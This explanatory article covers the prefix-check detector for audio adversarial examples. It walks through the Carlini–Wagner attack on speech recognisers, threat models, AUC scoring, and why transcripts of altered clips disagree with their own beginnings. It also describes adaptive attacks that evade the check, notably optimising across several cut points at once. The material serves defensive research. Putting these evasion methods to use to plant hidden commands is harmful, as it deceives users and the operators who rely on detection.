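# Temporal-consistency checks for detecting audio adversarial examples

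## What is an audio adversarial example, and what does it take to detect one?

An audio adversarial example is a recording that an attacker has altered slightly so that a speech recogniser, a model that turns an audio waveform into text, outputs words the attacker chose. To a person, the clip sounds like the original sentence, perhaps with faint noise behind it. The attacker computes this noise, called the perturbation, sample by sample for one clip and one target phrase.

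Some researchers try to make recognisers immune to such clips, while others try to detect them. One detector, the prefix check, transcribes the first part of a clip on its own and compares the result with the start of the whole clip's transcript. The two should agree if the speech is natural but differ if it has been altered. How well the check works depends on how the recogniser produces its text, how attackers compute perturbations, and above all what the attackers know about the detector.

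### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of speech. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe how DeepSpeech, the open-source recogniser they attacked, turns that list into a sentence. A preprocessing step cuts the waveform into 50 frames per second and converts each frame into a description of its frequencies. A recurrent neural network then works through the frames in order, carrying a state from each frame to the next. For every frame, it outputs a probability for each letter from a to z, the space, and a blank symbol, ε. A three-second clip therefore yields 150 rows of 28 probabilities.

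A spoken letter usually lasts longer than a fiftieth of a second, so the decoder has to reduce 150 symbols to a few dozen letters. It merges adjacent repeats and then deletes the blanks, written ε. The sequence "aabεεb" becomes "abb" because the blanks keep the two b's from merging. A greedy decoder picks the most likely symbol in each frame and then applies this rule. A beam-search decoder considers many sequences at once and picks the most likely phrase.

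The data used to train such a network pair audio clips with transcripts but don't mark where each letter occurs in the clip (Hannun, 2017, *Sequence Modeling With CTC*). Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss avoids the need for these marks by adding up the probabilities of all the frame-by-frame sequences that collapse to the desired text, then taking the negative logarithm of the sum.

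For a two-frame clip and the text "a", three sequences shrink to the text: "aa", "aε" and "εa". If the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, and the rest to the blank, the sequences have probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. These sum to 0.80, so the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. If the network instead gave "a" a probability of 0.1 in each frame, the sum would be 0.19 and the loss about 1.66. A low loss means that the output is close to the text, wherever in the clip the letters fall.

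The loss is also differentiable, so calculus gives the direction in which to nudge any number that feeds into it. An attacker can use the same method that trains the recogniser, but nudge the audio instead of the network's weights.

Some recognisers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time rather than frame by frame. Whisper's encoder processes the audio, and its decoder produces the tokens. *Controlling Whisper* (Raina and Gales, 2024) explains that the probability of each token depends on the audio and on all the tokens before it. The attack needs only a differentiable probability for the text the attacker wants, and Whisper assigns one to any text, even though there are no rows of letters to merge.

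### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The attack that most later work builds on dates from 2018. Write x for the original waveform, δ for the perturbation and t for the target phrase. Ideally the attacker would find the quietest δ for which the transcript of x + δ is exactly t. Gradient descent cannot use that condition as it stands, because a transcript either matches or it doesn't, and a mismatch gives no hint about which way to move. Carlini and Wagner put a loss in its place:

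minimise ‖δ‖² + c · loss(x + δ, t), subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

The term ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared samples of the perturbation, so it penalises loudness. The loss is the CTC loss between the recogniser's output on the altered clip and the target phrase. A larger constant c puts more weight on producing the target phrase and less on keeping the perturbation quiet. τ is the maximum allowed peak of the perturbation.

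1. Set τ generously high and feed x + δ to the recogniser.
2. Compute how the whole expression changes with each sample of δ, working back through the network and the preprocessing step, and move δ a little way downhill. Repeat, for up to 5,000 steps.
3. Once the transcript equals t, lower τ and carry on from there.
4. Stop when no perturbation under the ceiling works, and keep the last one that did.

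The optimiser adjusts the entire clip at once. Earlier work on hidden voice commands had built its audio one frame at a time.

Distortion here means the loudness of the perturbation δ minus the loudness of the speech x, written dB_x(δ). A signal's loudness in decibels is 20 · log₁₀ of its largest sample. Distortion is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the speech. At −20 dB, the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the speech's peak, and at −31 dB it is about one thirty-fifth.

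That second figure is the average Carlini and Wagner needed. They took 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, chose ten wrong transcripts for each at random, and produced every one of them exactly. Each example took about an hour to generate on one graphics card. Each extra character in the target required a perturbation roughly 0.1 dB louder, while longer source clips made the attack easier, apparently because silencing existing sounds is easier than creating new ones. Making the system transcribe a phrase as silence took a perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech.

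CTC loss is slightly inefficient for this attack. If the recogniser already outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", the loss still rewards changes that raise the probability of the A. A second version of the attack stops optimising letters that are already the recogniser's top choice. This version lowered the average distortion to −38 dB, but it is guaranteed to succeed only against a greedy decoder.

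These perturbations are brittle because they are optimized to be as quiet as possible, not to survive changes to the audio. Carlini and Wagner found that a little random noise, too little to change the transcript of ordinary speech, is enough to destroy the target phrase. Many detectors test for this sort of fragility by slightly disturbing the input or the model and checking whether the transcript changes. But Carlini and Wagner also built examples that survive added noise, with about 10 dB more distortion, and others that survive MP3 compression, with about 15 dB more.

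### Newer recognisers

Speech recognisers newer than DeepSpeech are also vulnerable. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran the Carlini–Wagner attack against twelve recognisers of four designs, including Whisper and a CTC model built on wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech encoder. On ten of the twelve, all 100 altered clips produced exactly the target phrase. The lowest count was 92 out of 100, on a Whisper model running in 16-bit arithmetic.

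Adversarial audio is harder to make work through a loudspeaker, and the 2018 examples failed when played that way. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, optimised a perturbation across more than 700 simulated rooms at once, then played it from a portable speaker to a laptop microphone. His best version gave a perfect transcript in four of ten playbacks, but people could still hear the perturbation as noise.

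For the most recent systems, the evidence concerns a cruder attack that garbles the transcript without choosing the new words. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) measured the damage by word error rate, the number of word edits needed to turn the system's transcript into the reference transcript, divided by the length of the reference. On English speech, their perturbations raised the error rate from 2.4% to 27% for Qwen3-ASR, from 2.2% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini-transcribe and from 2.2% to 64% for VibeVoice-ASR.

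### What attackers want and what they know

A detector can be judged only against a particular attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every defender to specify that attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Attacks divide mainly by goal into targeted attacks, which make the recogniser output a chosen phrase, and untargeted attacks, which only make the transcript wrong. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting, since getting "sentense" in place of "sentence" achieves little. *TransferBreaker* (2026) argues that they matter, because an attacker who wants to evade moderation, keyword search or audit logging needs only an unreliable transcript. That seems right once the error rate reaches the levels Zhang and colleagues report. Targeted attacks are still harder, because any clip that yields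 the chosen phrase also has a wrong transcript.

The attacker's knowledge of the recogniser also matters. A white-box attacker can see its parameters and compute gradients through it, which the Carlini–Wagner attack requires. A black-box attacker cannot do this, so Zhang and colleagues optimised a perturbation against several public speech encoders together and relied on it to carry over to systems they had no access to.

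Attacks also differ in whether they take the detector into account. A non-adaptive attack does not. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that attackers know the method, because a method that many people use will not stay secret. This assumption is called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a small secret, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

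### Scores, thresholds and AUC

A detector gives each clip a suspicion score. For the prefix check, the score could be the share of words that differ between the two transcripts. The operator picks a threshold, and any clip that scores above it sets off an alarm. The alarm is true if the clip was altered and false if it was ordinary speech.

Suppose three benign clips score 0.0, 0.1 and 0.4, and three adversarial clips score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.25 catches all three attacks but raises one false alarm. A threshold of 0.5 raises no false alarms but misses one attack. No threshold classifies every clip correctly, because the benign clip at 0.4 scores higher than the adversarial clip at 0.3.

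AUC (also AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial clip scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. The three adversarial and three benign clips here form nine pairs. The adversarial clip at 0.3 scores higher than two of the benign clips, and the other two adversarial clips score higher than all three, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

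A detector with a good AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable, so the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold matters at least as much as the AUC. For example, suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary speech, in a service where one clip in a thousand is adversarial. Every thousand clips would then produce about 50 false alarms and 0.9 real ones on average, so roughly one alarm in 56 would be real.

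### Why a non-adaptive test is a weak one

The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises an objective with one term for loudness and one for the target phrase, but none for evading a detector. If the resulting clips have some odd property that gives them away, that may only be because the objective did not penalise it. An adaptive attacker would add that penalty.

The classic demonstration, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), examined ten detectors of adversarial images. Three of them use a neural network trained to tell adversarial images from natural ones, and two of these, by Grosse and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues, work in much the same way. On handwritten digits, these two caught at least 98% of the attacks that were made without regard to them. On colour photographs, catching 70% of attacks meant false alarms on 40% of natural images, too many for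 practical use even without a stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks to fool the detectors as well as the classifier. For one of the two detectors, they merged classifier and detector into a single function with an extra class, "adversarial", and ran their usual attack on it, aiming for an ordinary class. The new attack succeeded every time against both detectors, with only about 10% more distortion.

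Much the same happens with speech. Pizarro and colleagues noticed that altered clips often lose their target phrase when the recogniser runs at a different numerical precision, so they built a detector that compares transcripts across three precisions. It reached an AUC of 0.92 for attacks on one of their CTC models using German speech. They then attacked their own detector by minimising the average loss over all three precisions. Every attack produced its target phrase, the AUC fell to 0.48, and the noise in the altered clips was only about 1 dB louder.

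A detector that an adaptive attacker can beat may still be useful if beating it takes a lot of distortion. When Pizarro and colleagues combined their precision test with a measure of the recogniser's uncertainty, the adaptive attack again evaded detection, with a detector AUC of 0.47, but on that same model the noise had to become about as loud as the speech, so anyone listening would notice it. Evaluations of adaptive attacks should therefore consider how much distortion an attack needed as well as whether it succeeded.

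Carlini and colleagues call success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and consider such a test to be of very little use on its own. Adaptive attacks run by a defence's own inventors are not conclusive either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences, including the prefix check, though nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. Often the inventors had reused an attack designed against an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

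## How does the prefix check work?

The prefix check grew out of a failed attempt to borrow defences from image recognition. Many image defences alter the input slightly before the model receives it, which is meant to destroy the perturbation but leave the picture intact. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) tried four such defences on speech. They rounded the audio samples to a coarser scale, smoothed each sample with its neighbours, halved the sampling rate and then restored it, and passed clips through an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it.

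The autoencoder damaged ordinary speech so badly that the word error rate on Common Voice clips rose from 27.5% to 57.6%. The other three partly restored the original sentence when the attacker had not planned for them. But an attacker who included the same alteration in the optimisation beat each of them on at least 90% of clips. On clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, the average distortion of these attacks rose from −36 dB to −21 dB against the halved sampling rate and to −11 dB against rounding. At −11 dB, the attack is easier to hear because the perturbation's peak is more than a quarter of the speech's.

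Yang and colleagues then asked whether a property specific to audio would work better. The property, which they called temporal dependency, is that each stretch of a speech signal is related to the stretches before and after it. Pin-Yu Chen, a co-author at IBM, explained in TechTalks' *Protecting AI models against audio adversarial attacks* (2019) that speech recognisers already exploit this property, so a defence might too. Yang and colleagues presented the detector they built on it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019.

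### The procedure

To run the prefix check, the operator needs a working recogniser, a cut point k between 0 and 1, and a threshold.

1. Cut the clip at k and keep the first part. With k = 1/2, a four-second clip leaves a two-second prefix.
2. Transcribe the prefix.
3. Transcribe the whole clip.
4. Trim the longer transcript until both have the same number of words.
5. Count the word edits that turn one into the other, and divide by the number of words kept.
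6. Flag the clip as adversarial if the result is above the threshold.

Write p for the transcript of the prefix, w for the transcript of the whole clip, and m for the number of words in the shorter of the two. The score is then

score = edits(p₁…pₘ, w₁…wₘ) / m

An edit substitutes, inserts or deletes one word. A score of 0 means the transcripts match up to the end of the shorter one.

In an interview, Chen described the check slightly differently, saying that it splits the clip into two or more parts and transcribes each one. The published algorithm transcribes only the first part on its own.

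The check does not require a correct transcript. Word error rate normally compares a recogniser's output with the true transcript, but here it compares two outputs from the same recogniser, so consistent mistakes do not raise it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, DeepSpeech transcribed a benign clip as "and he leaned against the wa lost in reveriey" and the first half alone as "and he leaned against the wa". The recogniser evidently missed the end of "wall" both times, but the clip scores 0/6 because the first six words match. A recogniser with a word error rate of 27.5% could hardly pass a test that counted every error.

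### How much of the transcript to compare

The paper describes the trimmed transcript in step 4 both as the first fraction k of the full transcript and as the same length as the prefix's transcript. These descriptions match only if the speaker spreads the words evenly over the clip. One of the paper's benign clips has ten words, "then good bye said the rats and they went home". Half would be five words, but DeepSpeech transcribed the first half of the audio as six, "then good bye said the raps". Keeping only five words of the full transcript would leave the sixth word of the prefix's transcript with nothing to match.

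Yang and colleagues' evaluation code for *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples using Temporal Dependency* cuts the longer transcript to the same number of words as the shorter one. This usually shortens the transcript of the whole clip, but it can shorten the prefix's transcript instead. For example, an attacker may make a long sentence transcribe as a two-word command, while the first half alone still yields five or six words.

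Without trimming, even natural speech would score badly. The clip about the rats would need one substitution and four deletions to turn ten words into six, a score of 5/10. With trimming, it needs one substitution in six words.

### Three ways to score the difference

The paper reports results for the word error rate (WER) just described and two other scores. The character error rate (CER) counts edits to single letters and divides by the number of letters kept. The longest common prefix (LCP) is the number of words the two transcripts share before the first mismatch. The released code divides this count by the number of words in the longer transcript, with no trimming. A high WER or CER is suspicious, as is a low LCP, because LCP measures agreement.

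Yang and colleagues also print DeepSpeech's transcripts after they attacked the clip about the rats with a short, a medium and a long target phrase. The scores below come from applying the released scoring rules to those transcripts, with k = 1/2.

| Whole clip | First half | WER | CER | LCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| then good bye said the rats and they went home | then good bye said the raps | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/22 = 0.05 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
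| hey google | he is | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0/2 = 0 |
| this is an adversarial example | thes on adequate | 3/3 = 1.00 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 0/5 = 0 |
| hey google please cancel my medical appointment | he goes cancer | 3/3 = 1.00 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0/7 = 0 |

In the second row, both transcripts have two words and neither word matches. In the third row, the code keeps "this is an" and compares it with "thes on adequate", so all three words differ. Any WER threshold between 0.17 and 1 would separate the benign clip from the three attacks. These clips were chosen as illustrations, and the scores overlap somewhat over a full test set.

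The rows also show that WER is coarse on short transcripts. "Hey google" allows only three scores (0, 1/2 and 1), so one wrong word changes the score by 1/2. CER has finer steps, and "raps" for "rats" counts as a small error. However, accidental overlap lowers CER. "He is" and "hey google" share their first two letters, so the attack in the second row scores 0.50 by characters and 1.00 by words.

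CER also has the advantage of ignoring differences in word spacing, because the scoring function removes all spaces before it compares letters. Tramèr and colleagues also noticed this when they obtained the original source code. Suppose the recogniser wrote "goodbye" as one word in the prefix and "good bye" as two in the whole clip. The five words "then goodbye said the rats" would be compared with "then good bye said the", and the WER would be 3/5 for a difference no listener could hear. With the spaces removed, the letters are identical and the CER is 0. Tramèr and colleagues used CER when they attacked the check because, they said, it was the simplest score and all the scores performed about equally well.

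LCP did worse than the other two measures in the original tests, and its definition suggests why. The code divides by the length of the longer transcript, so a perfectly consistent clip doesn't score 1. The clip with "the wa" scores 6/9, or 0.67. On the project page of Yang and colleagues, another benign clip reads "and then what happens then" and its first half reads "and then", which is just as consistent but scores only 2/5, or 0.40. Some of the variation in LCP therefore reflects how many words the speaker said before the cut. A single early error also removes the credit for every later word, even if the rest of the transcripts agree.

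### What the released code does with the audio

The released code passes the whole waveform to DeepSpeech together with a shortened length, and the network stops at the corresponding frame, so the recording itself is not cut. The preprocessing code that Carlini and Wagner published for their attack gives the network each frame along with the nine frames on either side of it. Yang and colleagues say in a comment that they use the same decoding framework. If their version keeps that arrangement, the last frames of the prefix contain information from up to about 0.18 seconds after the prefix ends.

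The effect is probably small and confined to the last word, but errors in benign clips tend to occur there, as with "raps". A system that actually discarded the rest of the recording would give the network silence at that point instead. Anyone who builds the check that way should measure its scores again rather than rely on the published ones.

Two other details would matter in a working product. If either transcript is empty, which could easily happen when a recording opens with a pause, the number of words kept is zero, so WER and CER become zero divided by zero. The code also stores its edit counts as 8-bit integers, which have a maximum of 255. Clips of about four seconds stay well below that limit, but a long dictation has enough letters to exceed it, which could corrupt the CER. Both problems are in the code rather than the method. The code was written for an experiment on 50 benign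 and 50 adversarial clips, so anyone deploying the check would have to handle these cases themselves.

### Where to cut

Most of the paper's results use k = 1/2. Yang and colleagues also tried fixed cuts at 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, and found little difference. The AUC for WER on LibriSpeech stayed between 0.93 and 0.96.

A larger k gives a longer prefix with more words, so one word damaged by the cut adds less to the score. With k = 4/5, a ten-word sentence leaves about eight words to compare, and a single bad one adds only 1/8. But as k approaches 1, the prefix becomes the whole clip, so the two transcripts have to agree and every clip scores 0, including an attack. The best k must lie in between, and in the original test it was 4/5.

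The prefix check can fail when the prefix is very short. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents AudioShield, a privacy tool that alters a speaker's voice during a call so that an eavesdropper's recogniser garbles the words. The eavesdropper would run the prefix check to find out which calls have been altered. At k = 0.25, the check did no better than chance against AudioShield and three earlier attacks, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51. At k = 0.75, the AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.95. These perturbations mostly garble speech and seldom produce a chosen phrase, so the figures don't carry over directly to the Carlini–Wagner attack. But the most likely explanation, that a quarter of a short clip holds too few words for a meaningful comparison, applies to any attack.

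An attacker may know a fixed cut, so Yang and colleagues also tested a random one, drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8. An attacker who has prepared a clip to agree with itself at the halfway point then can't count on the defender cutting there. The defender draws the cut afresh for each clip, so it is the kind of secret that Carlini and colleagues allow. In the released code, the line that draws a random cut is disabled, and the user supplies a fixed cut instead.

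About one in twelve random cuts falls below 0.25, where the AudioShield tests showed no separation. Random cuts work especially badly with LCP because, unless the operator corrected for k, a perfectly consistent clip would score around 0.2 or around 0.8 depending only on where the cut fell.

### How short can a clip be?

Yang and colleagues tested their borrowed defences on a third collection of recordings, Speech Commands, whose one-second clips each contain a single word such as "yes", "stop" or "left". They did not test the prefix check on these clips because the temporal dependency in them "is not obvious".

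The prefix check is poorly suited to one-second commands because half of such a command is half a word. The model in that experiment was also a classifier that picks one label from a short list, so it produces no sentence whose beginning could be compared. With a single word on each side, WER can only be 0 or 1, and a benign "stop" cut off after "st" might well be labeled as another command.

The clips in the main tests were longer but still short, averaging 4.3 seconds for LibriSpeech and 4.0 seconds for Common Voice. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), who compared their later detector, *DistriBlock*, with the prefix check, also note that the check needs audio of a certain minimum length to work at its best. Neither team gives that minimum in seconds, and it may be better measured in words, because the score needs several words before the cut. If a four-second clip contains ten words,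 a cut at 0.5 leaves about five words and a cut at 0.2 leaves only about two. Many voice assistant commands are two or three words long, so the check is unsuited to some of the cases in which a hidden command would be most useful to an attacker.

### Choosing a threshold

Both the paper and the code report the AUC for the Carlini–Wagner attack instead of setting a threshold. For CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in popular songs, Yang and colleagues checked whether the clip was consistent with its first half and counted inconsistency as a detection. That rule would be much too strict for speech if applied literally, because it would flag the harmless clip about the rats over a single letter.

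An operator has to choose a more forgiving threshold. When Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer ran the check as a baseline, they set the threshold on a separate set of benign and adversarial clips, aiming for false alarms on at most 1% of benign clips while catching at least half of the attacks. A threshold chosen for one recogniser may not suit another, because a recogniser that often mistranscribes words cut in half will give higher scores on ordinary speech and so needs a higher threshold.

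### What the check costs

The second transcription takes up most of the time the check adds. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer timed seven recognisers on 100 clips each, using one Nvidia A40 graphics card. The fastest took 13 seconds, or 0.13 seconds per clip, and the slowest took 63 seconds. Transcribing a prefix should take no longer than transcribing the full clip, so the check should at most roughly double these times. If running time is proportional to the length of the audio, a prefix half the length of the clip adds about 50%. DistriBlock is much faster, at about 0.02 seconds per clip, because it examines probabilities that the recogniser has already computed.

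The two transcriptions don't depend on each other, so an operator with spare hardware can run them in parallel and lose almost no time. Live use adds a delay, because the cut point is a fraction of the clip's length and can't be calculated until the speaker has finished.

The prefix check requires no changes to the recogniser, no retraining and no adversarial clips to learn from. An operator can use benign speech alone to set a threshold for a given false-alarm rate, but needs attacks to measure how many the check would catch. The check uses only transcripts, so anyone who can submit two recordings and read the results can run it. DistriBlock also needs the recogniser's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), which presents a rival attack, describes the check as light-weight and simple, and as the only method at the time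 designed specifically to detect adversarial audio.

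## Why would an altered clip disagree with its own beginning?

Yang and colleagues offered their explanation as a hypothesis. Successive stretches of natural speech are correlated, so a recogniser should transcribe part of a recording much the same way on its own as within the whole. A perturbation that pushes the output towards a different text "may fail to preserve the temporal information of the original sequence", and the two transcripts of that part would then disagree. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, a 2019 paper by other researchers, states as fact that attack algorithms distort the temporal dependence in a recording.

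The argument has a gap because the check compares transcripts, not correlations in the waveform. It runs the recogniser twice on the same altered samples, once with the rest of the clip and once without. Any damage the perturbation did to the first two seconds is present in both runs, so it can't by itself make the transcripts differ. The runs differ only in whether they include the audio after the cut, so the disagreement must come from how the recogniser uses that audio.

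The hypothesis also fits badly with attacks that only garble the transcript. If disturbing the signal caused the disagreement, louder perturbations should be easier to catch. In their DistriBlock experiments, Pizarro and colleagues attacked seven recognisers with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the audio to make the correct transcript less likely. These perturbations averaged 24 to 27 dB below the speech, depending on the recogniser, while those from the Carlini–Wagner attack were quieter, at 31 to 54 dB below. Yet the prefix check had an average AUC of only 0.74 against projected gradient descent, compared with 0.95 against Carlini–Wagner. Perhaps a perturbation that garbles every stretch of speech garbles the prefix in much the same way whether or not the rest follows.

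### Processing the clip from both ends

A more specific explanation came in 2020 from Liu and Ditzler, in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*. The version of DeepSpeech they describe has two recurrent layers of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM). One works from the first frame to the last and the other from the last frame to the first. Write x_t for the input at frame t, f_t for the state of the forward layer and b_t for the state of the backward layer:

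- f_t depends on x_t and f_{t−1}
- b_t depends on x_t and b_{t+1}
- the letter probabilities at frame t depend on f_t and b_t

Mozilla's *Streaming RNNs in TensorFlow* (2018), a post by the developers of this version, explains that the network needs the entire recording before it can do much useful work, because the second-to-last step requires the last one, and so on back to the start.

If the operator cuts the clip after frame K, the forward states up to K stay the same. But the backward layer starts at K from an empty state instead of from b_{K+1}, which summarises everything after the cut. This changes b_K, which changes b_{K−1}, and the change can reach the first frame.

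According to Liu and Ditzler, natural speech survives the cut because its temporal dependency stays mostly intact, whereas the attack produces the desired output without modifying the hidden states accordingly. Their description of the attack is imprecise, since a perturbation can affect the output only by changing those states. It would be more accurate to say that the attacker's words rely on backward states that the end of the clip helped to produce, and lose that support when the end is removed.

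Liu and Ditzler print DeepSpeech's transcripts for longer and longer prefixes of Carlini–Wagner clips. Two of their examples are below.

| k | Target: "this is an adversarial example" | Target: "hello google please cancel my medical appointment" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | the ma n dver | hte |
| 0.5 | the man everycont oude | strage inlee |
| 0.6 | the me an avercontds | strig goleple a caov |
| 0.75 | this i an adversariral | srig gonlile o ca aske rymma |
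| 0.9 | the maan edvery contisarial examply | il e gioglepleas i caase hymemal |
| 0.95 | the i an edvery conti oudisarial exampley | elli google pleas i caace hy memalunt |
| 1 | this is an adversarial example | hello google please cancel my medical appointment |

In the clip with the longer target, the first 30% of the audio yields three letters and the first half yields two nonsense words. At k = 0.9 the string "gioglepleas" resembles "google please", so the prefix contains some evidence for the target, but not enough to spell it. At k = 0.95 only one word in seven is right. Clips with this target lasted 4.5 to 7.8 seconds, so removing the last 5% cut less than 0.4 seconds, yet it changed "hello" to "elli" at the start of the transcript. A change that far from the cut is hard to attribute to a word the cut damaged, but a backward layer could easily produce it.

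More audio doesn't steadily improve the match, either. In the clip with the shorter target, two of the four words are right at k = 0.75, but none of the five are right at k = 0.9. A third clip, with the target "hello google", gives the full phrase from k = 0.9 onwards.

These are a few chosen examples, and Liu and Ditzler did not run the same test on a recogniser without a backward layer. They also point out that removing the beginning of a clip should disturb the forward states in the same way, which nobody had tested. Their own attack gives their account some support, because it makes the output depend less on the backward states and is much harder for the check to detect.

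### What the attacker's objective leaves out

A simpler explanation is that the Carlini–Wagner objective contains a loss for the whole clip but none for any part of it. Many perturbations would make the whole clip yield the target phrase, and the objective does not favour the ones that would also make the first half yield the first few words. Carlini and Wagner found that a little random noise is enough to destroy the phrase, and removing the end of the clip is another disturbance that the perturbation was not optimised to survive.

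Developers train recognisers to transcribe natural recordings correctly, and the first half of a natural sentence is itself a short natural recording. Its transcript therefore tends to match the beginning of the full sentence's transcript. Nobody has optimised the first half of an altered clip to produce a matching transcript on its own, so the two may disagree.

This explanation and the backward-layer one fit together. The backward layer is the route by which the end of a clip affects the opening words, and the objective does nothing to keep those words stable when the end is gone. Where both differ from the original hypothesis is in what they predict for an attacker who adds the prefix to the objective:

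minimise ‖δ‖² + c · [loss(x + δ, t) + loss((x + δ)_k, t_k)]

Here (x + δ)_k is the first fraction k of the altered clip, and t_k is the part of the target phrase it should yield. If adversarial perturbations inherently destroyed temporal dependency, this attack should fail or need far louder noise. If instead the prefix's transcription fails to match t_k only because the objective omits it, the attack should work with little extra noise, though perhaps only at the cuts included in the objective. The backward-layer account also leads to this second prediction, because each cut starts the backward layer in a different place and gradient descent can adjust for any cut in the objective.

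Yang and colleagues ran this attack themselves. When they optimised clips for a cut at 1/2, the AUC for character error rate was 0.52, close to chance, if the check also cut at 1/2, but 0.97 if it cut at 2/3. For clips optimised for a cut at 2/3, the AUC was 0.54 at 2/3 and 0.91 at 1/2. The attack had made the transcripts agree only at the cut it was optimised for, without restoring a general property of natural speech.

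Tramèr and colleagues then optimised for cuts at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 at once. Their clips produced the target phrase and passed the check every time, and this carried over to cuts in between. The median peak of the perturbation rose from 41 to 46 units on a 16-bit scale, or about 1 dB. If the original hypothesis were right, passing should have required a much larger increase. Two other attacks, which altered parts of the clip separately, had failed, and Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that temporal dependency matters. The use of later audio can also explain that failure.

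### A recogniser on which the check cannot work

A limiting case, derived here rather than tested experimentally, shows how much the check depends on later audio. In this case, a recogniser with a greedy decoder has letter probabilities at each frame that depend only on that frame and earlier ones. It is run on a clip of T frames and then on the first K frames alone.

1. The first K rows of probabilities are identical in both runs, because none of them depends on anything after frame K.
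2. The greedy decoder therefore picks the same K symbols both times.
3. Merging repeats and deleting blanks cannot change a letter that is already there. If frame K+1 repeats the symbol in frame K, the two merge into one letter. Otherwise the new frame adds a letter or nothing.

The prefix's transcript is then exactly the opening of the full transcript. For example, if the whole clip gives the symbols "aabεbc", its transcript is "abbc", and the first four symbols give "ab".

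On such a recogniser, every clip would have a character error rate of 0, altered or not, so an attacker would pass the check without even knowing about it. The AUC would be 0.5 because every pair of clips would tie. The word error rate could be slightly above 0 if the cut left the last word unfinished ("can" for "cancel"), but that can happen to any clip.

Real systems come close to this case. In the same 2018 post, Mozilla announced that DeepSpeech 0.2 would replace the backward layer with one that does not depend on future steps, so that the software could transcribe live. The post's sample code still sets nine frames of context, which suggests that the model still uses about 0.18 seconds of future audio. With a look-ahead that short, cutting the clip could change the letter probabilities only in the last few frames before the cut.

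The decoder matters as well as the network. The sample code uses beam search, which can replace an early word when later letters make a different phrase more likely. *Confucius4-R2T2* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a recogniser for live transcription, defines a "stable-prefix" model as one that only ever adds to its released text, whatever the audio signal. They note that restricting the audio encoder to past sound doesn't guarantee this, since the decoder may still revise its text. The restriction isn't necessary either, because a system can hold words back until they are settled. The definition covers adversarial audio too, so comparing the text such a model has released at the cut with its final text would never reveal an attack.

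Recognisers can also get later context through attention, which lets the network draw on other parts of the recording at each step, instead of through a backward LSTM. Four of the seven recognisers in the DistriBlock experiments work this way, two based on wav2vec 2.0 and two Transformers. On these four, the check's AUC against the Carlini–Wagner attack was between 0.98 and 0.99. Liu and Ditzler's explanation for DeepSpeech therefore seems to be a specific case of a more general one, in which later context can come from either mechanism.

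### Why ordinary speech also disagrees a little

A recogniser that uses later audio will sometimes revise its transcript of natural speech too, and the cut itself can cause errors, most simply by splitting a word. In *Analyzing the Quality and Stability of a Streaming End-to-End On-Device Speech Recognizer*, Shangguan, Knister and colleagues (2020) studied a Google recogniser that displays text while the user is still talking. It might show "my open" before "my opinion". DeepSpeech's "raps" for "rats" is probably the same kind of error.

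A cut can also remove context that the recogniser needs to transcribe a word correctly, even when the word itself is complete. In Huang and colleagues' example, "I have two cats", the transcript changes from "I have to" to "I have too" and finally to "I have two" as the prefix grows, because the last words sound alike. A cut at the wrong moment would give this harmless sentence a word error rate of 1/3. More context can also introduce errors. When Huang and colleagues fed growing prefixes to a recogniser built for complete recordings, the number of correct tokens sometimes fell as new audio changed how earlier words were transcribed.

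The decoder can also contribute to the disagreement. Many systems combine the network with a language model, which scores how plausible a sequence of words is, and a few more words can change which candidate ranks first. In the DistriBlock experiments, an English recogniser had an AUC of 0.97 without a language model and 0.91 with one. The language model may have corrected benign prefixes differently from whole sentences, or turned the garbled prefixes of attacks into real words. The AUCs alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

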